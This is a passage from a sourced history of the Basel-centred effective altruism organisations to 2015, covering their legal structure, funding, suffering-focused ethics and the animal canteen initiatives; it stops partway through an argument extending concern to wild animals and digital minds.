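# German-speaking effective altruism and the origins of suffering-reduction research, to 2015

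## Which organisations were these, and what did they mean by reducing suffering?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. Between about 2012 and 2015, a small group of Swiss and German effective altruists, centred on Basel, built the organisations that first paid people to research how to reduce suffering in the far future. The group began as the Swiss chapter of a German humanist foundation. It campaigned for animals, raised money from professional poker players and housed the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which dates from 2013. The institute is now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London, and according to EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* it now focuses on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems.

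The wider movement was young too. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* traces its roots to a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, but the charity evaluator GiveWell was founded only in 2007, and Giving What We Can, a community of people who pledge part of their income, in 2009. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when seventeen people voted to call a new umbrella organisation the "Centre for Effective Altruism". In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 813 respondents counted themselves as members. About 71% of those surveyed supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one cause to do with the far future, AI risk or existential risk. Interest in the far future was therefore common, but the Basel group was unusual in focusing mainly on the great deal of suffering it might contain.

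### Whose suffering, and how much it counts

The definitions of effective altruism used in and around the group differ more than they first seem to. Lucius Caviola, who co-founded the group's later foundation and once directed it, asks in *Effective altruism* what we should do with limited resources if we want to do the most good. This leaves open whose good counts and what the good consists of, so one can accept his definition and reject the next two. *Effective Altruism*, which the Giordano Bruno Stiftung in Germany wrote for a joint project with its Swiss chapter, specifies whose good counts by making the aim to improve the lives of as many sentient beings as possible. Sentience Politics, the group's project for political campaigns on behalf of animals, went further and made its goal to reduce as much suffering as possible.

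The Giordano Bruno Stiftung used a thought experiment of Singer's to win over newcomers. Someone in a 500-euro suit walks past a pond, sees a child drowning, and wades in although it will ruin the suit. The argument is that it would be inconsistent for the same person to refuse to give 500 euros that would save a child elsewhere. This works on any view on which saving a life is worth a suit, whether or not suffering matters more than happiness, so the argument's popularity in the group is not evidence of a special concern with suffering.

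Sentience is the capacity to feel, in particular to suffer or enjoy. A being can have it without language or much intelligence. If sentience is the criterion for moral concern, a very large number of animals qualify. The foundation put the number slaughtered each year at around 60 billion. Wild animals, which suffer from hunger, disease, predation and early death, also qualify. Computer programs or simulated minds would be included too if any of them could feel, a possibility called digital sentience.

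Antispeciesism is the view that a being's species is no reason in itself to count its interests for less. On this view, it is wrong to give a hen's pain less weight than an equally bad human pain merely because a hen feels it. Hens and humans can still have different interests; hens have no interest in voting, for example. Whether hens feel pain as bad as ours is a separate, empirical question.

Neither sentience nor antispeciesism tells us how to weigh suffering against happiness. Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Its usual foil is classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness, subtracts suffering, and prefers whichever outcome has the larger balance. Here is a small example with made-up numbers. A hundred people can live in one of two ways:

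- In the quiet outcome each person has 1 unit of happiness and nobody suffers. The totals are 100 units of happiness and 0 of suffering.
- In the rich outcome each person has 10 units of happiness, but one of them also goes through an agonising illness worth 100 units of suffering. The totals are 1,000 and 100.

A classical utilitarian scores the quiet outcome at 100 and the rich one at 1,000 − 100 = 900, and so prefers the rich one. A strict negative utilitarian counts only suffering, scores the quiet outcome at 0 and the rich one at −100, and so prefers the quiet one. Intermediate views count each unit of suffering *w* times as much as a unit of happiness. The rich outcome then scores 1,000 − 100*w*, which is above 100 only if *w* is less than 9. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness therefore also prefers the quiet outcome, while still caring about happiness. Not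 every suffering-focused view fits this formula, since on some views no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, and there is no agreed scale for measuring the units.

The two approaches agree in many practical cases. Under both, it would be better to cure the illness in the rich outcome. They differ most over whether to bring new beings into existence, and so over the far future, where nearly everyone concerned does not exist yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that delays in technology might be an enormous loss, because they postpone the settlement of space and with it many billions of happy lives. A strict negative utilitarian would see no loss in the absence of those lives, and would worry instead about how many lives in space would go badly.

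It is hard to tell from the group's formal papers which of these views it held. The charter of its later foundation, which the Effective Altruism Foundation publishes in translation, gives the purpose as improving the quality of life of as many sentient beings as possible, as far as possible, by scientific methods. It then lists poverty reduction, the reduction of animal suffering, international cooperation and stability, and a responsible approach to future technologies. The purpose clause does not name artificial intelligence, but "future technologies" could easily include it. A classical utilitarian could accept all of these aims. Sentience Politics' wording is better evidence of a suffering-focused outlook, though it comes from only one project.

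### Associations and foundations

The group worked first through associations and then through a foundation. In Swiss law, an association (*Verein*) is an organised body of people, and a foundation (*Stiftung*) is a pool of assets dedicated to a purpose.

A Swiss association needs at least two people to form it and written articles that state its purpose, its resources and how it runs. It needs no state approval and has no state supervisor (Jakob, Huber and Rauber, *Nonprofit Law in Switzerland*, 2009). Under the Swiss Civil Code, members have equal votes, and their general meeting appoints the committee and may dismiss it at any time. Members can also dissolve the association whenever they choose (*Civil Code of the Swiss Confederation*, 1907, Legislationline's English version as of 2017).

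A founder creates a foundation by dedicating assets to a purpose. In practice, when Jakob and colleagues were writing, the federal supervisor expected at least CHF 50,000 of starting capital. A foundation has no members who could vote the board out. The Federal Supervisory Authority for Foundations' *FSAF annual review* gives the lack of owners or members to act as a check as the reason for state oversight, which began in 1912. The supervisor makes sure that the money serves the declared purpose, can issue binding instructions, and in serious cases can remove the board. But Jakob and colleagues add that it may not second-guess decisions within the board's discretion, which is large when the purpose is as wide as the one above. The trustees could move money from animal campaigns to AI research without amending the charter, except for gifts that donors had tied to a particular project.

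To be exempt from tax, an organisation of either legal form must serve the general public interest without pursuing its own interests. The federal tax administration's 1994 guidance lists animal protection and development assistance among its examples. Work outside Switzerland can also qualify, which suited a group that passed much of its money on to international charities. Donors to an exempt charity may deduct their gifts, up to a limit, if the charity has its seat in Switzerland.

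In theory, associations are an awkward fit for tax exemption. The law requires the money to be tied irrevocably to the charitable purpose, but an association's members can rewrite its articles by unanimous vote, and no supervisor oversees them. The tax administration exempts associations anyway, and both of the group's associations obtained the status. The Effective Altruism Foundation reports that Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH) became tax-deductible somewhat earlier than GBS Switzerland, the humanist foundation's Swiss chapter. Some large early donations therefore went to EACH, which also hired some of the employees. Both bodies paid for the same projects, so their separate accounts should not be read as a division of labour. In 2014 EACH carried about CHF 180,000 of the roughly CHF 795,000 that the two allocated between them, so GBS Switzerland's books alone omit more than a fifth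 of the money.

### The organisations and their names

The entrepreneur Herbert Steffen and the philosopher Michael Schmidt-Salomon created the German parent organisation, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung (GBS). GBS's *Structure* (2011) gives the date of the foundation's official recognition. Most of the dates for the Swiss bodies come from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. For Raising for Effective Giving (REG), the poker fundraising project, the year comes from EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* and the month from the GBS.

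| Organisation | Dates | Legal form to 2015 | Purpose | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBS | Recognised 15 April 2004 | German foundation | Evolutionary humanism, a secular and science-based alternative to religion | Carried on separately |
| GBS Switzerland | Activity reports from 2013; inactive since November 2015 | Association, Basel | Swiss chapter of GBS, then effective altruism | EAF |
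| EACH | Activity reports from 2013; dissolved 15 December 2015 | Association, Basel | Effective altruism, through projects shared with GBS Switzerland | EAF |
| EAF | Charter of 24 July 2015; in liquidation since 16 December 2024 | Foundation, Basel | Better lives for as many sentient beings as possible | CLR continues the research |
| FRI | Founded July 2013 | Project of the two associations, then of EAF | Research on how to reduce suffering | Took the name CLR in March 2020; independent UK charity from the end of 2021 |
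| REG | Launched July 2014 | Project of the two associations, then of EAF | Donations from poker professionals to effective charities | Remained an EAF project |
| Sentience Politics | Founded 2014 | Project of the two associations, then of EAF | Political campaigns for animals | Independent association since 2017 |

"Project" in the table means that one of the larger bodies did the hiring and kept the accounts. In its accounts for 2016, FRI describes itself as both an EAF project and "a recognized club in Switzerland", which presumably means an association in its own right. It leaves its finances entirely to EAF in the same accounts, so financially it was a project.

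It is unclear when Sentience Politics began. Its *Transparency* page gives 2014 as the founding year, but the summary for 2013 from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) already assigns about a quarter of that year's spending to a project of that name. Either the work began before the formal launch or someone applied the name afterwards. When the project became independent, its research on animal advocacy moved to a new Sentience Institute, as EAF's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics* announced.

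The organisations' names are easy to confuse. EAF's German name is Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, which the 2015 accounts shorten to EAS, so EAS and EAF are the same body. Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF Germany* page shows that a separate association in Berlin also had the German name, although an association is not a *Stiftung* in the Swiss legal sense. Two organisations have used the abbreviation EACH. The association that used it up to 2015 no longer exists, and Effective Altruism Switzerland, a national group with around 200 active members, uses it now.

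Later descriptions also credit the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) with work that predates its charter. EAF writes that "we" founded CLR in 2013 and REG in 2014, and Sentience Politics calls itself a 2014 project of EAF. But EAF had no charter until July 2015, so any reference to it before then can only mean its predecessors or the people who ran them.

The term "s-risk", short for a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, needs the same care. EAF credits CLR with developing the concept to describe a class of risks from advanced AI. People who worried about vast future suffering in 2013 may have had much the same thing in mind, but the term did not exist yet, and they were not necessarily thinking of AI.

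### The end of 2015

In November 2015 GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF and became inactive. EACH was dissolved on 15 December, presumably by a vote of its members, since the code leaves that decision to them unless the association is insolvent or a court steps in. According to the year's accounts, the new foundation received CHF 289,006 from GBS Switzerland and CHF 6,502 from EACH. The founding period ended with these changes, because one foundation now held the projects and money that the two associations had shared.

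The transfer also changed who was in charge. The associations had fee-paying members (fees made up 7% of income in 2013) who could legally remove the committee. After the transfer, GBS Switzerland's members still had an association, but it no longer ran anything. EAF answered to a foundation board and, above that, to the federal supervisor in Bern. According to Effective Altruism Foundation's *ANBI Information*, board members served without pay unless the foundation also employed them in another post.

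EAF's purpose also became harder to change. The charter reserves the founder's right to change it, but the Civil Code allows this only after ten years, which meant the summer of 2025 at the earliest. By then, according to EAF, it had been in liquidation for more than six months.

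## How did the Swiss chapter of a humanist foundation become an effective altruism organisation?

According to Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Chronologie der wichtigsten Ereignisse*, GBS, the German parent, held its first public event in May 2004, a ceremony for the eightieth birthday of Karlheinz Deschner, who wrote a *Criminal History of Christianity*. Ten years later the Swiss chapter was raising money from poker players and passing most of its funds on to charities abroad. The parent's humanism already contained some of the ideas behind that change, but the habit of asking which cause does the most good per franc came from elsewhere.

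### Evolutionary humanism and its campaigns

GBS calls its alternative to religion evolutionary humanism, a term that the biologist Julian Huxley, a former head of UNESCO, had introduced to the public in a 1961 essay. Michael Schmidt-Salomon, the foundation's spokesman, restated the position in a 2005 manifesto. According to Mocker's *Giordano Bruno Stiftung*, a profile on a Leipzig University site, the book sold more than 50,000 copies and helped make the foundation known.

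On this view, human beings are evolved organisms like any others, and a moral rule needs reasons that do not depend on a particular faith. GBS applied the second point in 2011, when the German parliament was debating whether to allow doctors to test embryos from artificial fertilisation before implanting them. GBS's ethics commission argued that adults in a liberal state may do as they like unless there are good reasons, valid for everyone, to forbid it. The main reason given for forbidding the tests was that early embryos have full human dignity. The commission held that this claim rests on religious conviction, which the state may not impose on people who do not share it, and concluded that parliament should allow the tests without restriction.

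The same test makes it harder to defend the belief that human interests come first. Members of GBS had already given up the most traditional defence, a divine order with humans at the top, and any who discounted an animal's pain had to find another justification. There are secular candidates, such as our capacity for reasoning or our ability to make and keep agreements, so humanism does not automatically lead to antispeciesism.

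Even so, most of the foundation's work was about religion. In 2007 it gave its Deschner prize to Richard Dawkins and presented a new council of former Muslims to the press. In September 2011 it helped organise a demonstration of about 15,000 people in Berlin against the Pope's visit. In 2012 it campaigned against the special labour law that benefits German churches as employers, and against circumcising boys without a medical reason. GBS spent 179,000 euros that year. The accounts in Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2012* show that the money went mainly to the circumcision campaign, work on great apes and a lawsuit over Bavarian university chairs to which Catholic bishops could veto appointments.

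An effective altruist would ask what else the money spent on that lawsuit could have achieved. GBS does not seem to have chosen its campaigns this way. It was concerned with rights and equal treatment, and someone who thinks a state is violating rights can reasonably object without first showing that no other violation is cheaper to fix. Still, how campaigns were chosen is the largest difference in method between GBS and the organisation its Swiss chapter became.

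### The prize for Peter Singer

The clearest link between the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung (GBS) and effective altruism is Peter Singer. On 3 June 2011 GBS awarded its ethics prize, worth 10,000 euros, to Singer and the Italian philosopher Paola Cavalieri. They had started the Great Ape Project, which demands a right to life, a right to liberty and a ban on torture for chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orang-utans. According to GBS's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2011*, these demands follow from evolutionary humanism, which holds that humans are not the crown of creation and should therefore treat other animals more responsibly, especially those with which they share most of their evolutionary history.

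Kinship and sentience are different grounds for concern about animals. A campaigner who starts from kinship will put chimpanzees first and may never get to hens. Someone who starts from the capacity to suffer has no reason to favour close relatives, except to the extent that they feel more, and will notice that farms hold vastly more animals than zoos do. Singer's work supports both kinds of campaign. GBS campaigned for apes, and even published a brochure arguing that chimpanzees and bonobos belong in the genus *Homo*, while its Swiss chapter worked mainly on farmed animals.

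The prize also drew protests from disability organisations because of positions they attributed to Singer, and the federal government's commissioner for disabled people, Hubert Hüppe, tried to stop the German National Library in Frankfurt from hosting the ceremony. GBS defended Singer and invited disability activists to a public discussion. It also relaunched the Great Ape Project in German, with a website from August 2011.

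GBS honoured Singer in 2011 for his work for animals. Its report mentions his writing on poverty only in passing, as part of his defence against critics on the left. Three years later, GBS introduced him to its readers as a past prizewinner and the founder of The Life You Can Save, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. The prize made that introduction easy, but it is weak evidence that the Swiss group came to effective altruism through GBS, because anyone could have found Singer's books and the English-language movement independently.

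### Who founded the Swiss chapter, and when

Neither the founding date nor the founders' names are clear from the organisations' own publications. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives the month GBS Switzerland stopped work but not when it started.

The parent foundation's reports narrow down the Swiss chapter's starting date a little. In September 2011 the Swiss Freethinkers held the Denkfest, a four-day conference of sceptics in Zurich with some 40 speakers. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung (GBS) supported it but did not mention a Swiss chapter in its account of the event, although it referred several times to an Austrian one in the same report. GBS listed ten new regional groups for 2011 and nine new regional and university groups for 2012. One of the nine was in Vienna and none was in Switzerland. Either the Swiss chapter already existed before 2011, or it began in 2013, or GBS did not count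 national chapters in these lists.

Swiss effective altruists had a network of organisations by the second half of 2013. Holly Morgan, a former executive director of The Life You Can Save, attended a camp they held and described it in The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Camp in Switzerland*. Her post is undated, but she mentioned FRI and wrote that it was less than two years since the term "effective altruism" was coined, and the same year EACH began. She listed what the Swiss community had "established": a branch of Giving What We Can, the Swiss GBS, a student group in Basel, three more student groups, FRI and, that summer, EACH to connect them.

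Morgan's list suggests that the Swiss effective altruists set up the humanist chapter themselves, as one of several vehicles for their work. The usual account, which the chapter's name also implies, is that a humanist association gradually converted to effective altruism. Morgan was a friendly visitor summing up a weekend and may have used "established" loosely, but the few dated records of individuals fit her version at least as well as the usual one.

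In 2012 Caviola, who later co-founded EAF, gave a talk at the University of St. Gallen, *Effective Altruism: Impact through Rationality*. He told students how to choose the careers that do the most good, described the cognitive biases that get in the way, and argued that helping the world may also help oneself. His summary of the talk doesn't mention churches or humanism. Career choice and cognitive bias were standard topics in the English-speaking movement, so at least one founder was already following its agenda.

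Adriano Mannino, another co-founder, was the foundation's president. When he left, the Effective Altruism Foundation called him "the main creative mind behind many of our activities" and credited him with helping to found and build the movement in the German-speaking countries over the previous four years. Farewell notices are usually generous, and this one is undated. But the foundation whose board he was leaving had no charter until July 2015, so the four years began in mid-2011 at the earliest. His work for effective altruism could therefore be as old as the Swiss chapter, or older.

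According to the notice, he left because of strategic differences with the management, a wish to concentrate on research and writing, and possible conflicts of interest with new projects he planned to co-found. In it, the foundation as a whole described the goal it still shared with him as "reducing the suffering of all sentient beings", which is closer to a suffering-focused aim than anything in its charter. Sentience Politics was therefore not alone in using such language, though a phrase in a goodbye message is weaker evidence of the foundation's aims than a statement of purpose.

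The same small circle was probably active in both movements at once, so "conversion" is too strong a word for what happened in Switzerland. Effective altruism soon took up nearly all of the circle's time.

### Student groups, camps and a blog

The circle recruited at universities. Its Basel group had the name *frei denken uni basel*, roughly "free thinking at the University of Basel", which points to the same secular milieu as the Denkfest. The groups in St. Gallen and Bern belonged to THINK, The High Impact Network, an international network of effective altruism student groups. By 2014 GBS Switzerland was treating all three as local chapters, and the Effective Altruism Foundation has kept the year's counts:

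| Activity in 2014 | Number |
|---|---|
| Talks and meetups, *frei denken uni basel* | 20 |
| Talks and meetups, THINK University of Bern | 11 |
| Talks and meetups, THINK at the University of St. Gallen | 9 |
| Networking meetups | 6 |
| Three-day camps | 2 |
| Conferences (the Denkfest, as co-organiser) | 1 |
| Posts on the GBS Switzerland blog | about 70 |

There were also several talks at other universities. Three Swiss groups held 40 events in 2014, whereas the 38 regional and university groups of the German GBS held about 60 lectures and panel discussions between them in 2012. This comparison makes the Swiss look more active than they were, because a meetup can be a few people around a table, but their groups clearly met often.

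They also had a theory of why this was worth doing. In a talk on how innovations spread, the one that impressed Morgan most at the 2013 camp, the speaker argued that a movement only begins to grow by itself once it has reached roughly 10% of a social system. About 30 people were at that camp, most of them Swiss, so on this theory growth still depended almost entirely on deliberate recruiting. In 2014 the group followed up individually with people who had shown interest, set up an advisory board and furnished an office. GBS Switzerland and EACH allocated CHF 110,894 to movement building and operations that year, about 14% of their total allocations and nearly four times what they assigned to research.

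Besides poverty and careers, the camp had talks on personal identity, the difference between risk and uncertainty, and wild-animal suffering. Morgan wrote that effective altruists in Switzerland and Sweden seemed more interested in animal activism than those in English-speaking countries. She was visiting from abroad but was hardly neutral, since she spoke at the camp and came from an organisation that Singer had founded. She considered the group's greatest success so far to be a brief ban on meat in a university cafeteria, which she said led to 150 articles in national newspapers.

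Criticism of religion had more or less disappeared from the programme by then. The two associations divided their money for 2014 among REG, Sentience Politics, research, movement building with operations, and grants to other charities. None of these five headings is about churches, secular schooling or the rights of non-believers. The headings do not show the subject of every talk or blog post, and helping to run the Denkfest kept the chapter in touch with freethinkers. The chapter's blog posts from early 2015 include an interview with "our researcher" Brian Tomasik, FRI's director, on whether we should help wild animals (GBS Schweiz's *Brian Tomasik*). In another post, GBS Schweiz's *The ethics of impact* (2015), a former research scientist argues that ethical reflection is what makes well-meant actions effective.

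The chapter had a practical reason to avoid the subject of religion, though it may not have been the deciding one. It wanted donations for malaria nets and votes for vegetarian canteens, and had nothing to gain from the dispute that surrounded the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung (GBS) during the circumcision debate of 2012. The writer Micha Brumlik attacked GBS in the Berlin newspaper *taz*, presenting Giordano Bruno as the patron of modern antisemites. Schmidt-Salomon rejected the charge the same day. GBS also complained that the media had begun to portray it as the voice of a secular majority that wanted to curb the rights of religious minorities.

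### The joint project

The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung (GBS) and its Swiss chapter presented their joint project to German readers in *Effektiver Altruismus*. The surviving version dates from the second half of 2014, since it dates REG's launch to July "of this year".

The argument goes beyond Singer's drowning child. It starts from the claim that charities differ in effectiveness by several orders of magnitude and that many kinds of aid have no evidence behind them, so choosing well matters more than giving a little extra. GBS told readers that 200 euros could protect several hundred children against parasitic worms, or less than a euro each, and that treated children later earned 23% more. It added that someone on an average income who gives away 10% is still among the richest people who have ever lived. On this view, each monthly budget is a choice between a future in which the donor has a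 little more money and one in which hundreds of people escape suffering.

The group also argued that paying for an extra post at a good organisation may achieve more than spending money directly on aid, because the new employee can work on political causes of suffering and persuade others to give. If so, a donor should consider funding campaigners and fundraisers before buying bed nets. This may well be right, but the gain is much harder to measure than the number of children treated for worms, and the argument served the group's own interests because the people making it were campaigners and fundraisers.

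The organisations that GBS recommended fall into three groups:

- **Global poverty:** the evaluator GiveWell, two deworming charities (Deworm the World and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative), GiveDirectly, which hands cash to very poor households in Kenya and Uganda, and the Against Malaria Foundation.
- **Animals:** Animal Charity Evaluators, which does for animal charities what GiveWell does for aid, and Sentience Politics.
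- **Fundraising:** REG.

GBS could point to GiveWell's findings on the aid charities, but its own projects had no comparable evaluation. It called its Great Ape Project "presumably" very effective and said much the same of Sentience Politics, citing the press coverage of the Swiss initiatives and the leverage of political change. These reasons are sensible, but they fall well short of the standard of evidence that GBS demands from aid organisations in the same text.

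FRI is not on the list, although it had existed for a year by then and GBS Switzerland was collaborating with it on research. GBS also did not mention artificial intelligence, digital sentience or the far future. A German humanist who learned about effective altruism from this text in 2014 would have thought it was about poverty and farm animals. Perhaps the two organisations thought those causes were easier to explain to newcomers, or perhaps the German side did not share the Swiss interest in the far future.

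### The charter of 2015

By 2014 the Swiss chapter had outgrown its parent financially. GBS took in 218,000 euros in 2012, and in 2014 GBS Switzerland and EACH allocated about three times that sum, at the exchange rate of the time. Excluding grants that only passed through their accounts, they had about CHF 300,000 for their own work. A separate foundation was a natural next step, and its charter shows what the group kept from GBS.

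The purpose clause begins with the aim of improving the lives of "as many sentient beings as extensively as possible". In German, this is almost word for word the joint project's definition of effective altruism. The Effective Altruism Foundation also calls itself a think tank in the charter, as GBS does. The purpose clause does not contain the words "humanism", "enlightenment" or "religion".

The charter calls for helping "as many" sentient beings as possible and helping them "as extensively" as possible, and these goals can conflict. Suppose a sum of money could make life slightly better for 100,000 hens or very much better for 50 people. Spending it on the hens would help more beings, but spending it on the people might help more extensively. The charter has no rule for trading one goal off against the other, so the board has to choose. It can't decide by species alone, because people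 and hens are both "sentient beings".

Of the charter's fields of work, only poverty reduction has to be "evidence-based", a requirement that fits the GiveWell charities of the joint project. For animals, the charter aims to reduce suffering, a narrower goal than the better quality of life mentioned in its opening words. It also includes international cooperation and future technologies, neither of which had appeared in the appeal to German readers the year before. The charter lists all these fields as examples ("in particular"), so the foundation could take up other causes.

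The group had already been paying for research through FRI, and a charter that has to last for decades must cover more than an appeal to new donors, so the addition of cooperation and technology does not prove that the group changed its mind between 2014 and 2015. But the Swiss had now written into their founding document a concern that their public work with GBS had left out. The charter also gives the foundation the task of developing "fundamental understandings" of effective ethical action, so the group no longer needed to justify research as a service to campaigns or fundraising.

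The Giordano Bruno Stiftung (GBS) withdrew from the joint project in stages. In December 2015 it added a note to its English text directing donors to EAF for advice. It completed the handover at the end of 2017. GBS announced that any donations for effective altruism it still received after that would go to the Great Ape Project.

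## What did the animal campaigns consist of, and how did they shape the group's thinking?

Up to 2015 the group campaigned for animals mainly by trying to change what canteens served. It started at the University of Basel and then, under the name Sentience Politics, took a similar demand to voters. Anyone who accepts the campaigns' argument about farm animals has to ask whether it also applies to wild animals, and perhaps even to computer programs.

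### The university canteen

In 2012 the student council of the University of Basel voted for a proposal from a group within the university to create what would have been Switzerland's first meat-free canteen. Opponents called a referendum against the decision. According to Swissinfo's *Students at University of Basel vote for vegan canteen*, the council then dropped the meat ban and asked only for more vegetarian and vegan menus, which the university provided.

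So meat probably never left the canteen's menu. Holly Morgan's camp report for The Life You Can Save describes a brief ban, which fits what the council resolved better than what the canteen did. Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Wieso will das Uni-Rektorat Studentinnen und Studenten bevormunden?* (2022), a hostile parliamentary question, exaggerates in the other direction by recalling the ban as a miserable failure.

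The menus did change, and for the spring term of 2013 Universität Basel planned two menus with meat and two without each day, plus one vegan menu a week. It's hard to tell how much the students contributed to this. The same plan also covered Swiss meat, seasonal vegetables, air freight and endangered fish, and the university had set up a sustainability office in 2012, according to C40's *Sustainable catering at the University of Basel*. The office might have cut back on meat even without the students.

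Swissinfo does not name the group that proposed the ban. Morgan credits the Swiss effective altruists, and their Basel student group is the obvious candidate. She is also the only source for the press coverage, which she says included a talk show and the 150 newspaper articles. If she is roughly right, the proposal brought a few students national attention at almost no cost, even though it failed in its original form.

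### How a popular initiative works

A Swiss popular initiative allows citizens to put a change in the law to a vote. Details differ between cantons and cities, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. A committee drafts its proposal and collects signatures from local voters. The canton of Basel-Stadt requires 3,000 and the city of Lucerne 800.
2. The authorities check the signatures, and then whether the proposal is lawful and feasible. If in doubt, they have to let it through.
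3. The government and parliament recommend a yes or a no. They can also offer a counter-proposal, usually a milder one.
4. The committee may withdraw its own proposal in favour of the counter-proposal. Otherwise the voters decide.

Lucerne is the best-documented example. According to Stadt Luzern's *Nachhaltige und faire Ernährung* (2017), Sentience Politics launched an initiative there on 24 September 2016 and handed in 1,298 signatures two months later. The city accepted 1,143 of them, comfortably more than it required.

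The procedure gives a small group a lot of influence. In the canton of Basel-Stadt, which had 105,748 eligible voters, 3,085 valid signatures obliged the government and parliament to take a position. They also gave the committee a page to make its case in the official voter booklet, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Abstimmung vom 4. März 2018* (2018).

### The canteen initiatives

Sentience Politics launched the Basel initiative, the first of the series, in the spring of 2014, according to its paper *Sustainable food*. The initiative would have added a section on diet to the canton's environmental protection act. The canton would have had to publish guidelines for eating less meat and other animal products, promote vegetarian and vegan menus in public canteens, and encourage cooks to train in preparing them. Every public canteen with more than one menu would have had to offer a vegan one daily. All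 of these measures would have been due within two years after the vote.

Lucerne's report also dates the start of Sentience Politics to January 2014. The project's own website gives the same year, though the city may have copied the date from there. A campaign that starts in January needs some preparation, so some spending in 2013 is not surprising, but about a quarter of that year's expenses is a lot for preparation alone. Most likely, the group launched the project publicly in January 2014 and recorded earlier animal campaigning under the same name in its 2013 accounts.

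The Basel initiative qualified in December 2015. By the close of the founding period, then, the group had got one canteen initiative as far as the ballot and had not yet faced a vote. The results came later:

| Place | Valid signatures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canton of Basel-Stadt | 3,085 | Voters rejected the initiative on 4 March 2018, with 32.9% in favour |
| City of Zurich | Not documented | Voters accepted a counter-proposal, with 60% in favour |
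| City of Lucerne | 1,143 | The committee withdrew; voters accepted a counter-proposal on 23 September 2018, with about 60% in favour |
| City of Berne | None (a proposal in the city parliament) | Parliament accepted it in October 2016 |

The percentages for Zurich and Lucerne come from Sentience Politics itself. The agenda in Gemeinderat Zürich's *153. Sitzung vom 10. Mai 2017* (2017) confirms that Zurich's city government had recommended rejection in June 2016. Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 4. März 2018* (2018) gives 19,948 votes for the Basel proposal and 40,689 against, with support at about 34% in the city itself and 24% in the suburb of Riehen. Sentience Politics took the result as a clear signal to restaurants that many people wanted more vegan food. A third of the vote is a good result for a proposal that parliament had opposed by 85 votes to 5, but people who voted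 for it would not necessarily order vegan meals regularly.

### What happened to the animals

In the Basel booklet, the initiative committee made only environmental arguments. It wrote that food causes a third of the environmental damage people do, that 80% of the world's soya goes into animal feed, and that politicians had neglected diet as a way to cut emissions. It did not mention the suffering of farm animals, although the initiative's text listed animal welfare among the effects that the canton's guidelines should cover.

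Arguing from the environment was ordinary political tact, and the campaign's motive was publicly known. In its press release *Gegenvorschlag zur Initiative «Nachhaltige und faire Ernährung»* (2017), the city of Lucerne explained that the foundation behind the initiative worked for animal welfare "and consequently" for a diet with little meat. But the environmental argument made it easier for politicians to accept the campaign's aim while leaving the animals out. Sentience Politics had asked Lucerne for a daily vegan menu and for public information on the effects of animal products, including their effects on animals. The article that parliament passed instead doesn't mention animals, plants or meat. It commits the city to promoting "sustainable nutrition" and to informing people about how diet affects the climate and the environment.

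The difference matters for animals because a canteen can become more sustainable by replacing beef with chicken, which causes many more animals to suffer. Beef does far more damage to the climate per kilo than chicken, but one cow yields as much meat as a hundred or more chickens. The vegan menu in the original proposals would have avoided this problem.

In 2016 the group tried a more direct approach through Sentience Politics, which launched an initiative in Basel to give non-human primates a constitutional right to life and to physical and mental integrity. It hoped this would set a precedent for other species. In *Primatismus* (2018), Suzann-Viola Renninger and Thorsten Buch objected that Swiss law already protected the welfare and dignity of all animals, and that the campaign was abandoning this tradition. When the proposal came to a vote, 74.7% of voters rejected it, according to Swissinfo's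 *Voters decline to give limited rights to non-human primates*.

### Why farm animals?

In the joint project with its Swiss chapter, the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung (GBS) gave several reasons for concentrating on farm animals. It pointed to the 60 billion animals slaughtered each year, most of them after a painful life in a factory farm. It also cited Animal Charity Evaluators' conclusion that work against animal farming prevents the most suffering per unit of money. Shelters and sanctuaries spend hundreds or thousands of dollars on each animal they save, whereas persuading someone to eat differently costs a fraction of that and may spare hundreds of animals. Yet almost all donations for animals went to pets. Finally, GBS claimed that the canteen initiatives brought press coverage and political leverage.

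These reasons closely match the criteria Sentience Politics still uses to choose campaigns: how much suffering a solution would prevent, how much progress extra resources would bring, and how little others are already doing.

Some of the estimates behind them are more secure than others. The figure of 60 billion presumably covers only land animals, so counting fish would strengthen the case. The claim about cost is harder to check, because nobody can easily observe whether people who say they will eat less meat do so, or for how long. Still, a campaign does not have to achieve much to do better than a shelter. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, Sentience Politics received CHF 112,524 in donations in 2014. At 1,000 francs per animal, a shelter could have saved about 113 animals with that money. A canteen campaign would do better if it spared a few hundred chickens over all the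 years in which it had any effect. GBS did not make the much harder comparison with other campaigns for farm animals.

The authorities questioned how much the initiatives could change. Basel's government objected that the initiative would affect only "a small target group", the users of public canteens, and that pressure to eat differently is counterproductive. Lucerne's government pointed out that, apart from the school day-care centres, the city administration had only one canteen, which already offered vegetarian food. The city had no direct control over the canteens of the companies it owned.

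Both governments were arguing for a no vote, but they knew how many canteens they had, so their objection weakens the claim that a new rule would change many meals. It weakens the claim about media attention less, because an initiative can attract attention even if it loses.

### From farm animals to wild animals and digital minds

GBS explained in the same text that sentience is what makes it possible for a being to benefit from rights and to suffer harm without them. It mentioned humans and other animals. With a few further premises, the same idea leads much further:

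1. Suffering is bad for whoever feels it, whatever the species.
2. Hens, pigs and cows can suffer, so their suffering counts.
3. Suffering is no less bad when nature causes it. Many wild animals can suffer, so theirs counts too.
4. What a mind is made of is as irrelevant as its species. If a computer program could suffer, its suffering would count.

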